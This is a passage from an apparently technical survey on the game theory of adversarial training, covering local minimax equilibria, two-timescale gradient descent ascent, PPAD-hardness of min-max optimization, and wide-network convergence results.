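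*How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) found that the largest eigenvalues were much higher after adversarial training than after ordinary training, but this doesn't show whether any eigenvalues are negative. A more direct test would be to freeze the altered images and continue training the network. If small changes to the weights lowered the loss on those images, the network and images would not be a local Nash equilibrium, but the network could still be the learner's best choice against an adversary who responds to it.

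## Local Stackelberg equilibrium

In a local Stackelberg equilibrium, as in a local Nash equilibrium, both players consider only small changes, but the adversary can respond to the learner's change. This matches the order of moves in adversarial training, and gradient descent ascent can converge to such an equilibrium if the adversary updates fast enough. But some games have no local Stackelberg equilibrium, and in others an attack far from the equilibrium one can do far more damage.

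### Definition

For zero-sum games, Jin and colleagues call (w\*, a\*) a local minimax point if there are a distance δ₀ > 0 and a function h, with h(δ) shrinking to 0 as δ does, such that for every positive δ up to δ₀,

f(w\*, a) ≤ f(w\*, a\*) ≤ max over a′ within h(δ) of a\* of f(w, a′)

for every w within δ of w\* and every a within δ of a\*. The left inequality means that a\* is a local maximum against w\*. The right one means that if the learner moves by at most δ, the adversary can bring the loss back to at least its old level by moving at most h(δ).

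An equivalent definition uses a local version of the robust loss,

φ_ε(w) = max over a within ε of a\* of f(w,a).

The pair is a local minimax point if a\* is a local maximum against w\* and w\* is a local minimum of φ_ε for every small enough ε.

The two radii have to be independent because weights and changes to the data have different units. Take

f(w,a) = −w² + 5wa − a²

at the origin, where the loss is 0. If the learner moves to w, the adversary can bring the loss back to 0 by moving about 0.21 times as far. If we measure a in units one tenth the size, the same response is 2.1 times as far. A definition with h(δ) = δ would accept the origin in the original units and reject it in the new ones.

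### The second-order test

Suppose f is twice continuously differentiable and both players can move in every direction. Both gradients are then zero at a local minimax point, as at a local Nash equilibrium. Let A be the Hessian in w, B the Hessian in a, and C the matrix of mixed second derivatives. If the learner moves by u and the adversary by v, the loss changes by about

½ u·Au + u·Cv + ½ v·Bv.

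If all the eigenvalues of B are negative, the adversary's best response is v = −B⁻¹Cᵀu. Substituting it gives

½ u·Su, with S = A − CB⁻¹Cᵀ.

The Schur complement S measures how the loss curves for the learner once the adversary has responded. If S has a negative eigenvalue, the learner can lower the loss despite the response, so the pair is not a local minimax point. If all the eigenvalues of S are positive, the pair is a strict local minimax point. *Finding Second-Order Stationary Points in Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Luo, Li and Chen, 2021) uses the fact that S is the Hessian of φ when f is strongly concave in a.

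In the example above, A = B = −2 and C = 5, so S = −2 + 25/2 = 10.5. The origin is not a local Nash equilibrium, because when a = 0 the loss is −w² and the learner can lower it by moving away from w = 0. But the adversary's best response to w is a = 2.5w, which gives φ(w) = 5.25w². The learner's best choice is therefore w = 0, and the second derivative of φ is 10.5, which equals S.

The game sin(w + a) has no local Nash equilibrium, but it has local minimax points where w + a = π/2 and the sine reaches its maximum of 1. If the learner changes w by u, the adversary can change a by −u to return the loss to 1, so h(δ) = δ satisfies the definition. The second-order test alone is inconclusive here because A = B = C = −1, which gives S = 0. Every w belongs to such a pair, so the local concept doesn't narrow the learner's choice of w any more than the global one did.

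The test rarely applies directly to an image classifier with ReLUs. Such a network is linear in its input within each of many small regions, and cross-entropy is convex in the network's output. Within a region, the loss is therefore convex in a, and B can't have only negative eigenvalues. Local maxima lie where regions meet or at the limits on the perturbation. If every pixel is at its limit and every slope points strictly outward, a small change in w doesn't move the adversary's local best response, so the pair is a local minimax point only if it is also a local Nash equilibrium.

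### When global solutions are not local ones

In ordinary minimization, a global minimum is always a local minimum too. The corresponding statement about Stackelberg equilibria is false. Jin and colleagues give the example

f(w,a) = 0.2wa − cos(a),

with w between −1 and 1 and a between −2π and 2π. For small w, the robust loss φ(w) is about 1 + 0.63|w|, so the learner should choose w = 0. The adversary then has two best responses, π and −π, and both pairs are Stackelberg equilibria.

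Neither point is stationary. At (0, π), the slope in w is 0.2π, or about 0.63. If the learner moves to w = −0.1, the highest loss the adversary can cause near a = π is about 0.94. To raise the loss above 1, the adversary has to jump to a point near −π, where the loss reaches 1.06. The definition of a local minimax point doesn't allow such a jump.

This game's only local minimax points are (−1, 2.94) and its mirror image (1, −2.94). At (−1, 2.94) the loss is 0.39, and neither player can do better with a small move. But the adversary could switch to a = −3.34 and raise the loss to 1.65. A learner who tested only nearby attacks would prefer w = −1 to w = 0, even though the robust loss is 65% higher at w = −1.

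Yuri Evtushenko proposed an alternative definition in 1974. It requires only that the pair be a Stackelberg equilibrium of the game restricted to some neighbourhood of the pair. (0, π) satisfies this definition because the neighbourhood can be wide enough to include −π. Jin and colleagues object that the property isn't truly local, because whether a pair qualifies can depend on the loss far away from it.

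Some games have no local minimax point, even on a compact set. Let f(w,a) = a² − 2wa, with w and a in [−1, 1]. Since f is convex in a, the adversary's local maxima can only be at a = 1 and a = −1. At a = 1 the loss is 1 − 2w, so the learner can keep lowering its loss by raising w until w = 1, where a = 1 is no longer a local maximum. By symmetry, there is no local minimax point at a = −1 either. The game still has two Stackelberg equilibria, at w = 0 with a = 1 or a = −1, because the worst-case loss φ(w) = max_a f(w,a) = 1 + 2|w| is smallest at w = 0.

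Jin and colleagues prove that a Stackelberg equilibrium is also a local minimax point under two conditions. For every w, all of the adversary's local maxima must be equally damaging, and f must be strongly concave in a near each of them. Then, when the learner moves slightly, the local maximum near a\* also moves only slightly and remains a global maximum, so an adversary who searches only nearby causes as much damage as one who searches everywhere. The cosine example fails the first condition, because for any nonzero w one of the two local maxima is worse for the learner.

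Ma, Yao and colleagues (2023) give a weaker condition in *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems*. It requires only that, for every w near w\*, the distance from a\* to some global best response is at most a fixed multiple of ‖w − w\*‖. The adversary may have other best responses far away, as in the sine game.

### Gradient descent ascent with a fast adversary

Gradient descent ascent repeats the updates

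w ← w − (η/τ) ∇_w f(w,a), a ← a + η ∇ₐ f(w,a),

where η is the step size and τ is the adversary's speed relative to the learner's. With small steps, the method converges to a stationary point from nearby if every eigenvalue of the matrix with rows (−A/τ, −C/τ) and (Cᵀ, B) has a negative real part. Call such a point stable.

Jin and colleagues show that if B is invertible, then as τ grows, some of the eigenvalues approach those of B and the rest approach those of −S/τ. A point therefore remains stable for all large τ exactly when B has only negative eigenvalues and S only positive ones, which is the test for a strict local minimax point. The theorem does not cover degenerate points, where B is not invertible. Intuitively, a fast adversary stays close to its local best response, so the learner moves down the local robust loss.

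At a fixed speed, the match can fail in both directions. In the game −w² + 5wa − a², the eigenvalues sum to 2/τ − 2 and have product 21/τ, so the origin is stable only if τ exceeds 1. At equal speeds, the players circle the origin if their steps are very small and spiral away from it if the steps are larger. More generally, when each action is a single number and A is negative, a strict local minimax point is stable once τ exceeds |A|/|B|. This threshold is ½ for the earlier game −½w² + 2wa − a², so equal speeds were enough there.

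Gradient descent ascent can also settle at the solution of a different game. Take

f(w,a) = w² + 2wa + ½a².

The origin is not a local minimax point, because the adversary could raise the loss by moving in either direction. It is still stable when τ is less than 2. The learner's best response to a is w = −a, which leaves a loss of −½a², so the origin is the solution when the adversary moves first. The relative speed of the players thus has the same effect as the order of moves. For each fixed relative speed, Jin and colleagues also construct a stable point that does not solve the game under either order.

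Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, prove that a stationary point with invertible B is a strict local minimax point if and only if it is stable at every speed above some finite τ\*. A stable point that isn't a strict local minimax point becomes unstable above some finite speed. In their example, where each player chooses two numbers, the equilibrium is unstable at equal speeds and stable when τ exceeds 2.

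*On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent* (2022) estimates how fast the adversary has to be. Let κ be the ratio of the loss's largest curvature in any direction to its smallest curvature in the adversary's action. Near a Stackelberg equilibrium, a speed of order κ is enough, and some games require it. This is probably because the ratio |A|/|B| is largest when the learner's downward curvature is strongest and the adversary's is weakest.

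These results apply only when training starts close to an equilibrium, and the learner can't calculate the threshold without knowing the curvature at that equilibrium. Jin and colleagues give a separate guarantee for a learner who faces a nearly exact best response at every step.

Experiments with GANs give the theory some support. Fiez and Ratliff trained GANs on CIFAR-10 and on the celebrity portraits in CelebA, and found that the speed ratio significantly affected image quality. The best ratio depended on the regularization. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) found that GAN training could converge to points that were local Stackelberg equilibria but not Nash equilibria, and that both networks performed well there. This may explain why the generators that Berard and colleagues examined worked well despite failing the test for a local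 Nash equilibrium.

When each action is a single number, Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff prove that any point that is stable at equal speeds is a strict local minimax point, provided that the loss curves downward in a. They haven't proved this for actions with more than one number, but they rarely found counterexamples among randomly generated matrices.

### Degenerate points

Fiez and Ratliff note that in almost all smooth zero-sum games, every local Stackelberg equilibrium passes the strict test. Neural networks are an exception, as they are for local Nash equilibria, because the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units gives S a zero eigenvalue unless a regularizer removes the symmetry.

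B can be degenerate too. Ma and colleagues give an example from fair classification, where the learner wants to minimize the larger of its losses on two groups of people. The adversary chooses the weight a, between 0 and 1, that the first group gets. Since the average loss is linear in a, B is always zero. If the two losses are w − w³ and −w³, the game is

f(w,a) = wa − w³.

The point (0, 0) is not a local Nash equilibrium, because −w³ falls as w rises. But if the learner raises w slightly, the adversary can raise a by the same amount, which makes wa larger than w³. So (0, 0) is a local minimax point with h(δ) = δ.

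Gradient descent ascent can fail to converge to degenerate equilibria. The only local minimax point of the game f = wa is the origin, but when both players use step size η = 0.1, each gradient descent ascent update moves them about 0.5% further from it. The extragradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and uses them to update from the starting point. With the same step size, each update brings the players about 0.5% closer to the origin.

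Chae, Kim and Kim (2023), in *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points*, prove that a version of extragradient with a faster adversary can find local minimax points even when B is not invertible. They replace the Schur complement with a restricted one, which ignores any move by the learner that tilts the loss along a direction in which it was flat for the adversary. The adversary can gain by following the tilt, so the learner's curvature along such a move doesn't matter. For the remaining moves, the curvature after the adversary's response must not be negative. In the game wa, every move by the learner tilts the loss in this way, so there are no remaining moves to check.

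This condition is necessary only if h(δ)/δ stays bounded, so that the adversary never has to move more than a fixed multiple of the learner's distance. Ma and colleagues call local minimax points with this property calm. Their example of one that isn't calm is

f(w,a) = −w² + 2wa³ − a⁶ = −(w − a³)².

The adversary's best response is the cube root of w, which always brings the loss back to 0, so the origin is both a local minimax point and a Stackelberg equilibrium. But if the learner moves 0.001 from the origin, the adversary has to move 0.1, which is 100 times as far, and if the learner moves 0.000001, the adversary has to move 10,000 times as far. The restricted complement at the origin is −2, so the point fails the test of Chae and colleagues.

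Every local Nash equilibrium is calm, since the adversary doesn't have to move. If B has only negative eigenvalues, every local minimax point is also calm, because the best response −B⁻¹Cᵀu is linear in the learner's move u.

### An adversary with its own costs

Fiez and colleagues also define a local Stackelberg equilibrium for games that are not zero-sum, such as the one-message spam game. Let J(w,a) be the learner's cost and K(w,a) the adversary's, and let r(w) be the adversary's local best response. At a smooth minimum of K in a,

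∇ₐK(w, r(w)) = 0.

Differentiating this equation with respect to w gives

K_aw + K_aa Dr = 0, so Dr = −K_aa⁻¹ K_aw.

Here K_aa is the Hessian of K in a, K_aw is the matrix of derivatives of ∇ₐK with respect to w, and Dr describes how the response changes with w. By the chain rule, the total derivative of the learner's cost is

∇_w J − K_awᵀ K_aa⁻¹ ∇ₐJ.

The first term is the ordinary gradient, with the adversary's action held fixed, and the second is the effect of the adversary's response.

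A differential Stackelberg equilibrium is a pair (w, a) with a = r(w) at which this total derivative is zero and both the second total derivative and K_aa have only positive eigenvalues. In a zero-sum game K = −J, so ∇ₐJ is zero at a best response and the correction disappears. The second total derivative is then the Schur complement S, and the definition matches that of a strict local minimax point.

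In the one-message game, the learner's cost is (wx̂ − 4)² and the sender's is (wx̂)² + (x̂ − 4)². At w = 1 the sender chooses x̂ = 2. The ordinary gradient is −8, so gradient descent would raise the weight. But the sender's response changes at the rate Dr = −2, and the learner's cost changes with x̂ at the rate −4, so the correction adds their product, 8. The total derivative is zero and the second total derivative is 8, so w = 1 is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium.

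The derivative exists if J is differentiable, K is twice continuously differentiable and K_aa is invertible. The implicit function theorem then guarantees exactly one smooth response near the current one. Brückner and Scheffer's spam model meets the condition on K_aa if the sender's loss is smooth enough, because the squared penalty makes K strongly convex in the altered features. The trust-mark game fails it because the sender's gain is linear in a, so K_aa = 0, and the best response jumps when w reaches zero.

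Limits on the adversary's action can also create corners. Suppose the sender in the one-message game can't cut the feature below 2. The response still falls as w rises to 1, but then stays at 2. The total derivative at w = 1 is 0 from the left and −8 from the right. The learner should now continue to w = 2, where the score is 4 and the learner's error is zero.

The learner must also know K, because the correction depends on the adversary's second derivatives. In the original game without the limit, suppose the sender's penalty for moving the data is γ = 4 but the learner believes it is 1. The learner chooses w = 1 and has a squared error of 0.64, although w = 2 would have made it zero.

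## How hard a local equilibrium is to find

A game can lack both a local Nash equilibrium and a local minimax point. But it always has a stationary point if the loss is smooth and both players choose from compact convex sets. At a stationary point, neither player can gain to first order. In the worst case, finding even an approximate stationary point takes exponentially many gradient evaluations. Adversarial training may be easier than the worst case, because each perturbation affects only one image, and a learner with a good enough attack can minimize the robust loss directly.

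### Stationary points

A pair (w,a) is an ε-stationary point if

−∇_w f(w,a) · (w′ − w) ≤ ε and ∇ₐ f(w,a) · (a′ − a) ≤ ε

for every allowed w′ and a′. The left-hand sides estimate, from the slopes at (w,a) alone, how much a player would gain by moving to w′ or a′.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that an exact stationary point exists. The theorem says that a continuous map from a compact convex set to itself leaves at least one point where it is. Here the map is one step of projected gradient descent ascent:

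w → Π(w − ∇_w f(w,a)), a → Π(a + ∇ₐ f(w,a)).

If the loss is smooth, the map is continuous, and the projections keep both players inside their sets, so the map leaves some pair unchanged. At that pair, any step a player would take leaves the allowed set, and the projection returns the player to the same point. The tolerance ε is needed because a computer can usually only approximate such a pair.

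Stationarity is a weak requirement. In the game sin(w + a), every pair where the sine is 1 or −1 is stationary, even though −1 is the worst possible outcome for the adversary. In the game wa − a³/3, the only stationary point is (0, 0), where the robust loss is four times its minimum.

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) connects stationary points with approximate local Nash equilibria, in which neither player can gain ε or more by moving at most δ. Let G be the steepest slope of the loss and L its largest curvature.

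- If δ is below ε/G, every pair qualifies, because no move that short can change the loss by ε.
- If δ is below √(2ε/L), an approximate equilibrium always exists, and finding one is about as hard as finding a stationary point. Where the gradient is zero, a move of length δ gains at most Lδ²/2, which is less than ε.
- If δ is as large as the whole action set, there may be no such pair, and deciding whether there is one is NP-hard.

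In the sine game, for example, a learner at a peak who moves by up to 0.14 gains less than 0.01. The peak is therefore an approximate local Nash equilibrium for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.14, although the game has no exact one.

### Why gradient steps can cycle

The obvious way to look for a stationary point is to repeat the steps of gradient descent ascent until the players stop moving. In the game f = wa they never stop. With step size η, one simultaneous step gives

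w′ = w − ηa, a′ = a + ηw.

The cross terms cancel when we add the squares, so

w′² + a′² = (1 + η²)(w² + a²).

The players circle the origin, and each step of size η multiplies their squared distance from it by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, one loop takes about 63 steps and leaves them 37% farther out. With η = 0.01, a loop takes about 628 steps and leaves them 3% farther out, so smaller steps slow the drift but don't reverse it.

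This game isn't hard to solve, since the extragradient method reaches the origin, but it illustrates how min-max problems lack a guarantee that ordinary minimization has. In minimization, every sufficiently small gradient step lowers the loss, so training can't return to an earlier point. When two players push the loss in opposite directions, its value is a poor measure of their progress.

In the earlier game with two spam filters, suppose the provider starts with the link filter and the sender hides links, so that 50% of the spam gets through. The provider switches filters, which cuts the share to 10%. The sender then switches disguises and raises it to 60%, the provider switches back and lowers it to 20%, and the sender switches back and returns it to 50%. Every switch improved the result for the player who made it, yet both players are back where they started. Daskalakis and colleagues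 regard such closed paths as the main reason local min-max problems can be so much harder than local minimization.

### The end of a line

NP-hardness is an awkward measure for a problem that always has a solution, so computer scientists use a class called PPAD, which they define by a search puzzle.

In one search problem, arrows join 2¹⁰⁰ points, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out of it, so the arrows form separate lines and loops. A short program computes the next and previous points for any given point. Given the start of one line, the task is to find any other point where a line starts or ends. Such a point exists because the given line must end. Following the arrows will find it, but may take about 10³⁰ steps.

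PPAD contains every problem that an efficient program can translate into this puzzle. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient program can translate the puzzle into it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Finding the point in Brouwer's theorem is PPAD-complete, and so is finding a mixed Nash equilibrium of a two-player game that isn't zero-sum. No known algorithm solves a PPAD-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the size of the input.

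### From joint to independent limits

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an approximate local Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, but their hardness proof needs joint constraints, under which one player's allowed actions depend on the other's choice. Such constraints can force the players to stay close together. Take the loss

f(w,a) = F(w) · (w − a),

where F is a map for which a certain fixed-point problem is hard. The gradient in a is −F(w). The gradient in w is F(w) plus a term proportional to w − a, which is negligible if the rules keep w close to a. Both players' conditions then reduce to the same condition on F, so any stationary point solves the hard problem.

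Adversarial training constrains the weights and the perturbation independently, meaning the limits on one don't depend on the value of the other. Joint constraints make a local equilibrium hard to find even for some losses that are easy under independent constraints.

*The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial result for independent constraints. It covers games in which swapping the players' actions reverses the sign of the loss. If both players start from the same point and run the same algorithm, w and a stay equal, so the players can only reach a stationary point with w = a. Finding such a point is PPAD-complete, even for quadratic losses. Gradient descent ascent with equal speeds and a shared starting point therefore can't reach a stationary point of every such game in polynomial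 time unless PPAD = P, meaning every PPAD problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. The result left open whether a method that treats the players differently could do so.

*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026) shows that finding an ε-stationary point in a min-max problem is PPAD-hard, even when the only constraint is that each variable lies between 0 and 1. No algorithm can find one in time polynomial in the number of variables and 1/ε unless PPAD = P.

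The usual way to encode a fixed-point problem in a game is to make one player imitate the other. In a zero-sum game, if one player gains by moving closer, the other gains by moving away, so Bernasconi and Castiglioni encode information in the distance between the players. They start from a PPAD-complete problem about a circuit with feedback loops, where every wire needs a value of 0, 1 or "undefined" that is consistent with all the gates. Each player has a group of variables for each wire. The wire's value is 1 if the two groups are far apart and 0 if they are close together.

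A gate that reads a wire also disturbs the variables that represent the wire, by an unknown amount Δ. To handle this, the proof makes many copies of the variables and adds a term Mᵢ(wᵢ − aᵢ)² for copy i. The coefficients Mᵢ cover a wide range, so in some copies Mᵢ almost cancels Δ. The players' variables may also stay close together on a wire that should carry a 1, and by a fixed-point argument, no choice of loss in this construction can rule this out. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead design the loss so that any such failure gives a solution to a second PPAD-hard problem, which means every stationary point solves one of the two hard problems.

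### Counting queries

PPAD-hardness implies that a problem is intractable only if PPAD differs from P, which nobody has proved. A proof would also settle whether P equals NP, a question still open in November 2026 according to Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). Such assumptions can turn out to be false. OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, from which researchers had derived many other hardness results, in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes.

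*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound that needs no such assumption. Any algorithm that learns about f only by querying its value and gradient at chosen points needs a number of queries exponential in the number of variables, even if ε shrinks only polynomially as variables are added. This holds no matter how much computation the algorithm does between queries.

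The bound covers gradient descent ascent, extragradient and every other method that uses only losses and gradients. It is consistent with the theorems about a fast adversary, because those apply only when training starts near an equilibrium. A learner with the network's code could in principle use more than gradients, and the evidence that the problem is hard for such methods is still conditional.

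### Simple losses and few variables

*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is PPAD-hard even for quadratic losses with no squares and each variable in at most three terms. The difficulty therefore doesn't come from the complicated losses used in the earlier proofs. These quadratic losses are non-convex because they contain products of two variables that belong to the same player, like w₁w₂ in the two-weight network.

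*The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, June 2026) independently proves the hardness result for quadratic losses and translates it into games between teams whose members share a payoff but choose separately. Finding an equilibrium is easy with linear programming when each team has one player, but PPAD-complete when each has two.

Brute force still works if each player controls a single number. A grid with spacing proportional to ε contains an ε-stationary point, so about 1/ε² evaluations are enough to find one. But with 100 variables and a spacing of 0.1, the grid has more than 10¹⁰⁰ points.

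In *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) prove that when each of two players chooses a single number, a deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries to reach accuracy ε. The number of queries therefore grows at least exponentially with the number of correct digits. Twelve digits require about a million queries, up to a constant factor. The problem is CLS-hard even for an algorithm that can read the program for f. CLS is a class inside PPAD whose problems have a quantity that improves at every step. This matters little for adversarial training, which doesn't need twelve digits.

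The high-dimensional results require ε to shrink as the number of variables grows. Bernasconi and Castiglioni leave open whether the problem stays hard when ε and the smoothness of the loss are fixed.

### Where stationary points are cheap

Ordinary minimization doesn't have this difficulty, even when the loss is non-convex. A gradient step of size 1/L lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2L), which is more than ε²/(2L) whenever the gradient is longer than ε. If the loss can fall by at most B in total, the gradient's length must fall to ε or below within 2LB/ε² steps. With L = B = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 20,000 steps, regardless of how many weights the network has.

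Games that are non-convex in w but concave in a are also manageable. The learner can efficiently compute a nearly optimal attack and then lower the robust loss φ, so φ again measures progress in training. *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Wu, Gu and Yang, 2026) proves that a broad class of deterministic gradient methods needs on the order of ε⁻³ evaluations to make φ nearly stationary. Because φ can have corners, the paper measures stationarity on a smoothed version of it. Known methods match this bound up to a logarithmic factor. With noisy gradients, the order rises to ε⁻⁶. Finding a stationary pair (w,a) takes fewer evaluations, about ε^(−5/2) with the methods reviewed in *Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026).

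| Problem | What the algorithm finds | Gradient evaluations, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Non-convex minimization | Stationary w | ε⁻² |
| Non-convex in w, concave in a | Stationary pair | ε^(−5/2) |
| Non-convex in w, concave in a | Stationary point of φ | ε⁻³ |
| Nonconvex-nonconcave | Stationary pair | Exponential in the number of variables, if ε shrinks as variables are added |

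### How much this matters for adversarial training

All the lower bounds are for artificial worst cases. The first proof for independent constraints uses more than 2⁶⁴ copies of each variable. The quadratic result shows that a hard loss can have a simple formula, but the variables still have to form a carefully designed circuit. None of these papers shows that the loss of a network on real images has this structure.

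Adversarial training also lets the adversary attack the images one at a time, which the hard games don't have to allow. On CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images with 3,072 colour values each, the adversary controls about 154 million numbers, but the computation needed for the attack grows only in proportion to the number of images. Attacking a single image can still be hard, as Marro and Lombardi's NP-completeness result shows.

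If the learner can find the worst perturbation for any w, it doesn't need a stationary pair. Ostrovskii and colleagues cite a result that about ε⁻⁴ calls to an exact maximizer are enough to find a nearly stationary point of φ, even if the loss isn't concave in a. Exact attacks are infeasible for large networks, but Marro and Lombardi's tests on small ones suggest that ordinary attacks can come close. In some games, making the networks wide enough can also restore convergence.

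A small set of allowed perturbations can make the problem tractable without a maximizer. Ostrovskii and colleagues replace the loss with its Taylor approximation of order k in a. They prove that a nearly stationary point of the approximate problem is also one of the original problem, in the sense of φ, if the diameter of the adversary's set is at most of order

- ε for k = 0 or k = 1,
- ε^(2/(k+1)) for larger k.

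With k = 0, the learner ignores the attack and trains on fixed inputs. With k = 1, the approximate loss is linear in a, so on a round ball the worst perturbation goes the full radius in the direction of the gradient. Both cases need about ε⁻² evaluations. With k = 2, the set can be larger, of order ε^(2/3), but it must be a round ball, the algorithm needs higher derivatives, and the number of evaluations rises to ε^(−13/3). Higher orders would allow still larger sets, but the paper gives no efficient way to maximize those approximations.

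Ostrovskii and colleagues use adversarial training as one of their main examples, because an attack has to be small to go unnoticed. But a set of attacks too small to see can still be too large for their theorem. For ε = 0.01, the second-order limit on the set's diameter is about 0.05 times a constant. On CIFAR10, if brightness runs from 0 to 1, the usual attack limit lets each of the 3,072 values vary over a range of 0.06, so the set has a diameter of up to 3.5. The constant depends on how sharply the loss curves, and it would be large enough to allow this set only if the loss were very flat. ReLU networks don't satisfy the smoothness conditions. Ostrovskii and colleagues also show that their limits are nearly the best possible for Taylor approximation, though another method might work on larger sets.

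### Regret and correlated solutions

Another response is to look for a solution that is easier to compute. A player's regret is the difference between its total loss over many rounds and the loss it would have had if it had changed its actions in some fixed way. In a convex-concave game, if both players keep their regret low against every fixed action, their average actions approach a Nash equilibrium. In a non-concave game, keeping regret this low is NP-hard in general, because the player would have to find a global optimum even against an opponent whose action never changes.

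*On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) restricts the changes that a player may consider to a set Φ. A Φ-equilibrium is a probability distribution over pairs (w,a) from which neither player would gain on average by applying a change from Φ to its own action. The two actions can be correlated, unlike in a mixed Nash equilibrium. The history of a training run, with every step equally likely, is a distribution over such pairs.

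If Φ is a finite list, such as switching to any of 100 other networks, an efficient algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium for any tolerance ε. If Φ contains every shift of the player's action by a fixed vector of length at most δ, the players reach an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance of order δ² when each runs ordinary gradient descent. A local Nash equilibrium with the same tolerance is PPAD-hard to find, so allowing correlation makes the problem easier. If Φ contains every change of length at most δ, finding an equilibrium with a tolerance much smaller than δ² is NP-hard, even with only one player.

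In *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria* (2025), Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues prove that gradient descent also limits a stronger kind of regret, whose total grows only as the square root of the number of steps. But their equilibrium result is for convex games.

The game f = wa shows how much weaker these solutions are. When the players circle the origin in very small steps, w and a each average zero over a loop. Shifting every w by v would change the learner's average loss by v times the average of a, which is zero. The adversary would also gain nothing from a constant shift, so the endless cycle is a correlated solution.

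A distribution can also pass the test when most of its actions are poor. Suppose a learner with no adversary has loss sin(w) and uses the weights 0, π/2, π and 3π/2 equally often. Its average loss is 0, and it stays 0 if all four weights shift by the same amount. But the learner could get a loss of −1 by always using 3π/2.

Deployment is a further problem, because a real attacker doesn't have to repeat the attacks from training. In the game wa, suppose the learner picks a random point on a circle of radius 1 and uses its w-coordinate, and the attacker sees w before choosing a between −1 and 1. The average loss is then about 0.64, compared with 0 if the learner uses w = 0. The learner could average its past weights in this game, which gives w = 0, but in a neural network, averaging the weights of two good solutions can give a bad one, as in the two-weight network.

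## Wide networks and games that are convex in the networks' outputs

The worst-case hardness results apply to losses that can be far harder to optimize than the ones used to train networks. Most common losses, like the squared loss of the two-weight network, are convex in the network's output, though not in its weights. When two players each have their own very wide network, this convexity can be enough for gradient steps to reach a global Nash equilibrium. The same argument doesn't apply to an adversary who changes the inputs, but other proofs show that wide networks can reach a low loss in adversarial training.

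### Hidden convex-concave games

Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2021), in *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent*, call a game hidden convex-concave if its loss has the form

f(w,a) = L(F(w), G(a)),

where L is convex in its first argument and concave in its second. F and G are smooth maps, such as neural networks, from each player's parameters to that player's outputs. If the outputs F(w) and G(a) form a Nash equilibrium of L, then (w,a) is a Nash equilibrium of f.

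The earlier game with two spam filters becomes an example with one weight per player. Let the provider run the word filter with probability p = s(w) and the sender disguise words with probability q = s(a), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The percentage of spam that gets through is

L(p,q) = 50 − 40p − 30q + 80pq,

which is linear in p and in q. If the sender always disguises words, this is 20 + 40p. As a function of w it is 40 at w = 0, 55.2 at w = 2 and 59.3 at w = 4. The middle value is above the average of the other two, so the loss isn't convex in w. The equilibrium is still at p = 3/8 and q = 1/2, which the players reach with w = −0.51 and a = 0.

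If both players take very small gradient steps, the chain rule gives

dp/dt = −s′(w)² ∂L/∂p, dq/dt = s′(a)² ∂L/∂q.

The probabilities move in the same directions as if the players controlled them directly, but at speeds that depend on the slope of s. For the same slope of L, the provider moves about 640 times more slowly at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. The ordinary distance to the equilibrium (p\*, q\*) can therefore grow along the way. Flokas and his co-authors replace it with a distance H that gives more weight to regions where a player moves slowly:

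H = ∫ (z − p\*)/v(z) dz + ∫ (z − q\*)/v(z) dz, with v(z) = z²(1 − z)².

The first integral runs from p\* to p and the second from q\* to q. The speeds cancel when we differentiate:

dH/dt = −(p − p\*) ∂L/∂p + (q − q\*) ∂L/∂q ≤ L(p\*,q) − L(p,q\*) ≤ 0.

The first inequality follows from convexity and concavity, and the second from the definition of an equilibrium. H therefore never increases.

In the filter game, L is linear in each probability, so H stays constant and the players circle the equilibrium forever. They would converge if L were strictly convex in p or strictly concave in q. Adding penalties of 4(p − ½)² for the provider and 4(q − ½)² for the sender is enough to make them converge, and moves the equilibrium only from (0.375, 0.5) to about (0.376, 0.512).

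The result of training also depends on the starting point. If the two-weight network starts at (1, −1) and the correct output is 1, gradient descent with very small steps leads to (0, 0). The output has zero slope in both weights there, so training stops with a loss of 1. The convergence theorem excludes such starting points. It also requires each output to have its own separate weights, whereas an ordinary network uses the same weights for every input.

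### Two players with wide networks

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, allow shared weights but require very wide networks. In their hidden game, a player's action is the list of its network's outputs on n fixed training inputs. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of these outputs with respect to the weights, and σ its smallest singular value. If σ is positive, the player can produce any small change in the outputs by a suitable small change in the weights. If L also has curvature of at least μ in the learner's outputs, then

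‖∇_w f‖² ≥ σ²‖∇_F L‖² ≥ 2μσ² (f(w,a) − min over w′ of f(w′,a)).

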